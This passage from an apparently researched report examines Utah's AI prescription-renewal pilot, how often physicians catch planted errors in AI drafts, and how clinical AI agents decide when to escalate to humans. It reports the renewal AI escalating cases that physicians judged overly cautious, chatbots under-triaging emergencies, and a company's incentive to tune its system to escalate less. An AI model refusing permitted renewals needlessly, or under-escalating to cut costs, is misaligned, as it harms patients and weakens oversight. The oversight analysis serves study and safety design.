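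The state's main reason is sound for phase one but not for phase two, when no physician will make the fresh judgement before the patient gets the tablets. The board's objection then applies in full. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. To reduce this risk, the office proposes in its memo that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each blood thinner renewal and send any "yes" to a physician. It also proposes a compulsory physician visit at about day 90.

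The counterargument is that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* cites 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from people not taking their medication, but that figure covers every reason for missing medicine. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, and he included people who can't afford the drug. An AI renewal can help only some of that 30%. It probably does, but about three months into the pilot the office wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

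As a result of the dispute, the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. But the board still can't stop a pilot, so the people in Utah with the most clinical knowledge of what could go wrong have to persuade someone else to act.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, has mostly not intervened in Utah's AI prescription renewals. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states oversee, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the company needs that permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Perrone reported that it had signalled a hands-off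 approach. Utah's agreement does not limit the FDA's powers, so the agency could still intervene, but it cannot be relied on to stop the system quickly.

If the pilot ended, most patients would go back to their own doctor, another telehealth service, or a pharmacist's emergency refill. That is a decent fallback for patients who have a doctor, but a worse one for those who don't, whom the pilot is mainly meant to help.

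### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. As Fierce Healthcare reported them, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew the other 28% and escalated those cases. Physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and called the rest overly cautious.

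The share of all requests in which the AI recommended a renewal that the physician did not accept as it stood is

0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5%. For every 1,000 requests, that makes 65 cases. There were also about 87 needless escalations per 1,000, so the system sent too many cases to a physician more often than too few.

The 65 cases were not all mistakes. In each, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought so raises the figure from 91% to 97%, so the second physician agreed with the AI about two times in three. In the remaining cases, roughly 22 per 1,000 requests, neither physician was willing to renew based on the information the AI had gathered.

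In phase one, these doubts only delay the prescription. A physician who wants to see a recent kidney test can hold the prescription until it arrives. In phase two, all 65 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before review, so the patient might already be taking the tablets when the physician raises the same question. The state has said this review should happen soon after the prescription goes out, but the agreement doesn't give a number of days. In phase three, with a 10% sample, a physician would review only six or seven of the 65.

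The agreement sets no pass mark, so it doesn't establish whether 91% is good enough. Under the 95% mark in Utah's newer pilots, Doctronic would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if approval from either physician was enough. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether these results show that the system is ready.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The figures may still be right, but the company wants to reach phase two, where the same physicians would probably review the cases again. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides the office prepared for the medical board, lists an independent evaluation as under way. The slides also report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is a fair standard for judgement calls because doctors differ on those anyway.

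Agreement with physicians is a less useful standard when information is missing, because the physicians judged each renewal on what the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the AI and both reviewers would wrongly agree on the renewal. To find such errors, somebody would have to compare a set of renewals with the patients' full medical records or follow the patients afterwards.

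Most of the other safety evidence is reassuring, though limited. In about the first three months, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

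There was even less evidence before launch. Doctronic's proposal cited a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before launch. It is hard to see why it didn't, since Doctronic could have run its system on old renewal requests without sending any prescriptions.

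The results may also soon be out of date. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often physicians found it too cautious. Fewer needless escalations would be good for patients, but the same adjustment can easily make the system miss more necessary ones, and the 91% was measured before it. Doctronic also has a financial reason to escalate less, since Medical Economics reported that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit, and the company normally charges $39 for one. After any large adjustment, it would be sensible to restart the count of 250 prescriptions.

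### How much a 10% sample can find

Suppose the AI makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, and physicians check a random 10% of renewals in phase three. The chance that any one renewal has a serious error and is checked is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three from the Boston study, the AI would have to process about 30,000 renewals (three divided by 0.0001) for a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one such error. The agreement also allows a 5% sample, which would require about 60,000 renewals.

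If the clinic samples 10% of renewals, about 30 patients will get the wrong prescription before it can be 95% sure of having reviewed one of these errors. That number hardly depends on how common the error is. Reaching 95% certainty takes about 30,000 renewals for an error that occurs once in 1,000, and about 1,500 for one that occurs once in 50, but the system will have made about 30 errors in either case.

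If physicians recognise only half of the errors they see, as in the Boston example, the figures double to 60,000 renewals and 60 errors.

The pilot is far below these volumes. Even if the AI had renewed all 2,317 requests that Nonalgorithmic counted in nine months, reaching 30,000 renewals at that pace would take almost ten years. An error this rare might also not appear in the earlier phases. If each of the first 1,250 patients had one renewal and physicians checked them all, there would still be a 29% chance that the error had not happened yet.

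Sampling is also slow for the individual patient. If physicians review the month's renewals at the end of the month, a patient who got a 30-day supply on the first may have taken nearly all of it before anyone checks the renewal. The review can still protect the next patient, and it is a good way to notice that the system has become generally worse, but it isn't much of a defence against a rare and serious mistake.

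Besides random sampling, the agreement calls for a second AI system to review every conversation and for alerts about possible medication errors. Pharmacists will also still see each prescription. If the automated review works well, it could find far more errors than physicians find in their sample, but the agreement sets no target for how many it should catch. A simple test would be to insert known errors among the renewals and count how many the review detects.

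Physicians could also make better use of the same hours by choosing cases according to risk instead of at random. They might read every renewal of a blood thinner and very few for vitamin D, which is also on the list. The office's proposals for higher-risk drugs partly follow this approach.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

In early July, Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported seven months after launch that the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. Nonalgorithmic counted fewer than 600 completed requests by the end of September. If that is roughly the number of filled prescriptions, at most two groups of medicines can have reached the 250 each needs.

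That count is also hard to reconcile with a 72% renewal rate, unless many requests ended before the AI made any recommendation. Some people will have asked for a drug that isn't on the list, and others may have been unable to complete the label photo step and been left with a support email address. None of the published percentages show what happened to these people.

The agreement's twelve months ended in October 2026. Continuing it requires a decision by the office, which its FAQ still described as pending. Meanwhile, the wider programme was growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic that month alongside pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

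## How many errors doctors catch when they check AI drafts

The physicians who reviewed Utah's AI renewals agreed with 91% of them. That rate could come from a very accurate AI or from physicians who approve almost anything. Researchers distinguish between the two by giving doctors AI output with known errors and counting how many the doctors catch. The results so far are fairly discouraging for systems that rely on a doctor's approval before the AI acts, although they vary a lot with the kind of error and how much time the doctor has.

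### Four faulty messages out of eighteen

Patients send their doctors many messages through online portals, and AI can draft replies for the doctor to edit and send. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated the task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

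- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without hospital treatment

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

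These figures also imply that, for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft and still left the error in. So a hospital can't use the amount of text its doctors change to tell whether they are checking drafts, though researchers often use that measure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. That is somewhat reassuring, but edits can also be changes that don't correct errors, such as shortening a message or adding a friendly greeting.

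The simulation was small and the patients were fictitious. Doctors may read more carefully when a real child is ill, and they may notice more when they know the family. The figures also don't show how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis while writing their own reply. But the test was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. A doctor whose software makes one serious error in 200 drafts has much less reason to stay alert. After the task, 18 of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

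### Doctors who received wrong diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that tested a slower task in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

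Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to, scored the answers. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages include the three cases in which the second group also got good advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). These doctors seem to have handled errors much better than the doctors in the message study. They had more than twelve minutes per case, and their task was to make a diagnosis, not to approve a draft.

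The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret. Even a doctor who rejected all the bad advice would score lower with it than with good advice, because good advice helps. Some of the gap therefore comes from not having good advice rather than from automation bias.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by asking doctors for their own answers first. They built CORA, a system that looks up dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own.

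Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 of their own answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer in 31 of these.

Doctors kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who is already half persuaded by a wrong answer may be more likely to think a source supports it. Still, the citations may have made doctors more likely to accept some errors, although hospitals often ask for AI that shows its sources because they expect this to make errors easier to catch.

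### Why reviewers miss errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together several explanations from decades of research on automation. One is anchoring, in which people agree with a machine more often if they see its answer before forming their own. A doctor who opens a draft about a stomach virus has a diagnosis in mind before reading the mother's message closely. Fluent wording and citations add to the effect because readers take both as signs of accuracy.

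Reviewers are also less likely to catch errors when errors are rare. After approving a long run of good drafts, people stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Biro and colleagues suspected something similar in their study, where 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. Removing some of a clinical AI's errors may therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the remaining ones.

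Workload limits how closely anyone can read a draft. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI for documentation, respondents said they verified about 70% of the drafted content on average. They tended to check more if they had seen the software make errors and less if they had greater trust in it. Some may have sensibly focused on the risky passages and skimmed the rest, but the survey couldn't distinguish this from carelessness.

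The time that drafts save is also modest. NYU researchers found that drafts cut clinicians' reply time by about 7%, or 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing burden* describes a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which a Dartmouth-led team found that drafts could even add work. Comparing a draft with the patient's last blood test could easily take longer than 20 seconds. A hospital that buys the software to save time may therefore have to choose between saving time and checking drafts carefully.

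Some errors, such as words garbled by speech recognition, are easier to see than others. Reviewing notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false detail, and the least experienced of the six left it in.

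The same audit found six omissions. Most were probably minor, because doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. An omission is hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. The missed blood clot and the missed ketoacidosis were both omissions. The replies made sense but left out the most important instruction, which was to get help immediately.

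### Remedies that researchers have tested

One approach is to show doctors which outputs are more likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic light. This score was an average across three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

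The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together. The light probably accounted for most of the effect, because it pointed to particular cases. It also shifts some of the doctor's trust from one AI to three others. If all three make the same mistake as the first model, the light will be green on a wrong answer, and the doctor will have another reason to accept it.

The format of an AI's explanation also affects doctors' accuracy. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their accuracy the most, while a list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

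Some ways of correcting an AI draft can introduce new errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, by editing an AI draft directly, or by telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Nine doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, but a clinic that lets doctors revise drafts this way should at least require them to read the new version.

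Software could also check the draft before the doctor sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) presents a checker that compares drafts with similar local messages and sorts errors into categories. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they hadn't, so clinicians do seem to reject many of the worse drafts. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts involved subtle clinical reasoning, including missed escalations. A checker aimed at those errors would complement a human reviewer better than one that looks for typos.

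Asking doctors to commit to an answer first, as Chanda and colleagues did, should reduce anchoring, but it uses up the time the draft was supposed to save. Answering first may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important approvals.

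### When review makes the result worse

All of these remedies rely on the reviewer improving the result. Whether that happens depends on the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and the share of right outputs the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose an AI gets 5% of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but introduces errors into 4% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 wrong ones, leaving 20, and introduces errors into 38 of the 950 correct ones. The total is now 58 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 5.8%.

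In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *h* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils,

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *h*/(*c* + *h*). For this reviewer the break-even point is 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%.

| AI's own error rate | Error rate after this reviewer |
|---|---|
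| 20% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 4.4% |

The same reviewer greatly reduces errors from a poor system but adds to those from a very good one. If the reviewer caught only a third of errors, as the doctors in the message study did, the break-even error rate would rise to almost 11%. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged, which wastes the doctor's time but does no harm.

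The calculation keeps the two rates fixed, but in practice they would change. Reviewers who trust a good system will probably spoil fewer of its outputs and also catch fewer of its errors.

There is some evidence that real reviewers make good output worse. In the AMIE simulation, physicians' edits worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it. CORA correctly answered 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated its sources, while the doctors who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions, but the doctors would probably have scored higher by accepting every answer. *AI Consilium* also summarises randomised trials by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

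Since then, the gap between AI and individual doctors has grown on some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate program supplies the results.

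EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

A doctor who solves 36% of such cases may have trouble spotting the 17% of the AI's answers that are wrong. If, to use invented rates, that doctor caught 30% of the errors and overruled 15% of the right answers, the final error rate would be about 24%. The study can't supply real rates because its physicians worked alone and never reviewed MAI-DxO's answers. They might have done better as reviewers than their own scores suggest, since recognising a bad diagnosis is often easier than finding a good one.

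The comparison is also limited because the physicians were generalists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), and in practice they would refer many of the journal's cases to specialists. The result on the emergency cases is harder to dismiss because those cases are closer to ordinary work and the gap was still 33 percentage points. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the medical center where physicians supervised AMIE.

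### What the error count leaves out

The calculation counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. In the 5% example, the reviewer prevents 30 errors and adds 38, so review still reduces total harm if the average prevented error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the average added one. Catching a missed blood clot while adding an unnecessary appointment would easily exceed that ratio.

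This reply is good in principle, but it only works if reviewers catch the serious errors. In the message study, 15 of the 20 doctors missed the most dangerous error. In the automated checker's results, missed escalations also made up a larger share of the errors that remained in the drafts clinicians used. A hospital that relies on this reply should measure separately how often reviewers catch errors that could kill someone.

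The second reply is that reviewers know things the AI does not. Diagnostic tests give the doctor and the AI the same written case, so they leave out what a doctor remembers about a patient, such as that she halves her tablets or plays down pain. Sharma and colleagues found that much of the ophthalmologists' editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. An AI with access only to the record can't do this reliably.

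The argument for review depends on the reviewer knowing the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes the clinician in the room as someone who "presumably knows the patient". That is true of a family doctor who has seen the patient for ten years. But a telehealth physician working through a queue of prescriptions for strangers mostly sees what the AI has collected, so the argument for review is much weaker in that setting.

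Together, these points favour choosing which cases to review by risk, as Utah could with blood thinner renewals. CORA's citations offer one way to do this. Its answers were wrong 7% of the time when most of the raters saw support in its sources, and 34% of the time when they didn't. The reviewer in the worked example would barely reduce errors in the first group but would cut them in the second from 34% to about 16%. Cases where an error could be fatal would still deserve review, whatever the average error rate.

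### Who takes the blame

The third reply is that somebody has to be responsible. If parents put a child with ketoacidosis to bed because of an AI-drafted message, they need a person who must answer for it. A doctor who could lose their licence also has a reason to read drafts carefully.

Critics object that the doctor who reviews AI output mainly absorbs blame. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue that the standard model reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving them legally accountable for the decision. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues write that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn human review into cursory approval, which reassures people without protecting them.

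*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives an example from thyroid ultrasound. A doctor judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and faces a claim for delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. A cautious doctor will often order the biopsy. Liability therefore gives doctors a reason to be careful, but the easiest way to be careful may be to agree with the AI, even when their own judgement was correct.

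British medical defence organisations, which defend doctors against negligence claims, say clinicians must treat AI as "just another tool", according to *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026). The usual argument for keeping doctors liable when they use AI is that they already answer for decisions based on lab tests and scans they didn't produce. Removing their liability could also leave an injured patient to pursue a software company over a decision that no identifiable person made.

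That response justifies giving the doctor some of the responsibility, but not nearly all of it. A doctor can learn how often a lab test is wrong and in which patients, but errors in AI drafts are harder to predict, because forty excellent drafts can be followed by one that omits an important warning. The doctor also doesn't control the conditions of the review. The vendor determines how often the drafts are wrong, and the hospital decides how many drafts a doctor must clear in an hour and whether the screen shows the patient's recent tests.

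It would be fairer for each of them to answer for the part they control. A hospital could plant errors in its message queue, and Utah could do the same with its renewals. Both would need a safeguard to keep the errors from reaching patients. If most of a hospital's doctors miss a blood clot when working at their normal pace, disciplining the next doctor who misses one will do little for the patients whose messages are still in the queue.

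## Agents that must decide when to call a human

If doctors miss many of the errors in a long queue of AI drafts, it makes sense to send them fewer, better-chosen cases. In a live conversation with a patient, the agent usually has to decide for itself when to escalate. It may fail to escalate when the patient needs a person, leaving them with only software to talk to, or it may escalate needlessly, which takes up a clinician's time and makes other patients wait.

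### What sets off an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of warning signs, such as chest pain, a drooping face, or bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. Any match sends the case to a person, regardless of the model's output. Lists are quick and predictable, and a hospital can test one by typing in every sign on it. But a list covers only what its designers thought of, and patients describe symptoms in their own words. A man who writes that his coffee keeps dribbling out of one side of his mouth may be having a stroke without using any word on the list.

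A second model can also read the conversation and check the first one's decisions, and it handles odd wording better. A checker of this kind reviewed AMIE's replies in the simulation, and Doctronic's agreement calls for a second AI system to review every conversation. The checker adds less if it misses the same cases as the agent. If the agent misses 5 emergencies in every 100, a checker that catches 80% of those leaves one, while a checker built on the same model, with the same blind spots, might catch 20% and leave four.

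An agent can also escalate when its confidence falls below a set level, known as a confidence threshold. In principle this catches cases nobody foresaw, such as a rare combination of drugs, but it only works if the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

Designers can combine these triggers so that any one of them is enough to call a human, which reduces missed escalations but adds unnecessary ones. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a layered version in which a clinical model checks its own uncertainty, whether the case fits its context, and whether its output raises ethical problems, with a human in command at the top. Roy has not yet tested the design and leaves that to the next phase of the research.

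### Calibration and the cost of being wrong

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. If it is right in only 70% of them, it is overconfident, and a rule to escalate cases when confidence is below 90% will let through many that a person should have seen.

Besides being calibrated, an agent has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in the cases it gets right. An agent that gets 95% of cases right and reports 95% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the other 5%.

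Chatbots' confidence ratings seem to be a poor guide to when a human should be called. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases, asking for one of four levels of urgency and a confidence rating. In 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), the chatbot chose too low a level. It rated its confidence as high in all 23, as it did in about 96% of answers overall. A clinic that called a human whenever confidence was below high would have caught none of these errors. Sending a chatbot the same message three times and taking the majority answer raised the share of emergencies recognised only from 94.3% to 94.9%.

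Suppose an agent does have a usable estimate of its chance of error. Then it should escalate a case when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *H* is the harm if nobody corrects the error, and *C* is the cost of the review and the delay. Put differently, the threshold for *p* is *C*/*H*. If an uncorrected error is 50 times as bad as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it has more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

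*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for emergency referrals. The rule assigns one penalty to a needless referral and another to a missed emergency. The agent should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds the penalty for a needless referral divided by the sum of the two penalties. With penalties of 1 for a needless referral and 50 for a missed emergency, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%.

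The penalties for missed emergencies and needless referrals depend on the place as well as the patient. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same models under different sets of penalties. When hospitals have plenty of room, a missed emergency carries a penalty of 50 and a needless referral carries a small one. The penalty for a needless referral rises to 8 when hospitals are nearly full. If the penalty for a missed emergency stayed at 50, the threshold for referral would rise to 8/58, or about 14%. The benchmark lowers that penalty when hospitals are nearly full, which would raise the threshold further. Two patients with identical symptoms could get different advice because of how busy the local hospital is. That may be the right policy, but someone should choose it deliberately.

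The first rule also assumes that the reviewer corrects the error. In the study of AI-drafted messages, doctors caught about a third of the faulty drafts. If a review prevents only a third of the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. The agent should then consult reviewers less often when they catch fewer errors, which is a good reason to improve the review first.

A hospital can move a model's threshold, but this helps only if the model can tell sicker patients from healthier ones. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* separates errors caused by badly placed thresholds from errors in ranking patients, which no threshold can fix. Weilnhammer's team found that the 15 chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they set their thresholds. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's thresholds, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot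 recognised fewer emergencies. They tested this on reworded versions of the same cases, so the results may not hold for new patients.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested how the tool handles urgency. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one with added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 cases 16 times, for a total of 960 answers, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing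 one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level for each case beforehand.

In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to an emergency department. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.

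The 51.6% miss rate is less reliable than it looks because the 64 answers came from only four cases on two conditions. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency all 128 times. It seems to have had trouble with patients who are getting worse but don't yet look very ill. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

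The other five misses all came from the version of a diabetic ketoacidosis case that included blood tests. When the patient reported only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent him to the emergency department all 16 times. The numbers are small, but agents with access to medical records may be more prone to such misses, because they will receive many more reassuring results than a chatbot does.

Normal test results also removed the crisis message, a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal lab results, which have no bearing on the danger. Of 14 cases that involved suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in four and never appeared in 160 attempts at the other ten. It also appeared more reliably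 for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. The banner did not work like a fixed list of warning signs, which would have been better for a crisis message.

OpenAI told Medical Economics that it welcomed the research but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which it built for conversations with follow-up questions. It also told CNBC that the tool's availability was still limited, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*

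*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to OpenAI's point about conversations. The researchers ran the same 60 cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a level in 17% of answers to the original prompt. The figure was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases the way a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same reworded messages.

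Every free-text miss was advice to be seen urgently, typically the same day and often with a condition attached. In the diabetes case, the models told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he had no way to check. Two AI judges scored many of these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample rated the answers on these cases as safe, and didn't think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

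So the 51.6% is not a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients. The true rate could be lower, for the reasons Fraile Navarro's team gives, or higher, because real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out.

Conditional advice also leaves it to the patient to escalate. If the man with diabetes has no ketone strips, or lies down and falls asleep, nobody finds out. A clinic's agent could ask for his ketone reading, wait half an hour and page a nurse if he didn't answer. Tests that score a single reply can't show whether an agent would do this.

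Other tests have mostly found lower miss rates, with large differences between products. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, chose too low a level for 12.5% of emergencies in the *Nature Medicine* cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, including 50 high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 chose too low a level in 4 of these cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

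In the psychiatric test, seven of the 15 chatbots recognised every emergency on which clinicians clearly agreed, but chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of the other cases. Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Erring in that direction is probably right when the chatbot only gives advice, but it is more of a problem when each of those answers adds a case to a nurse's queue.

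### PatientAgentBench and the routine request

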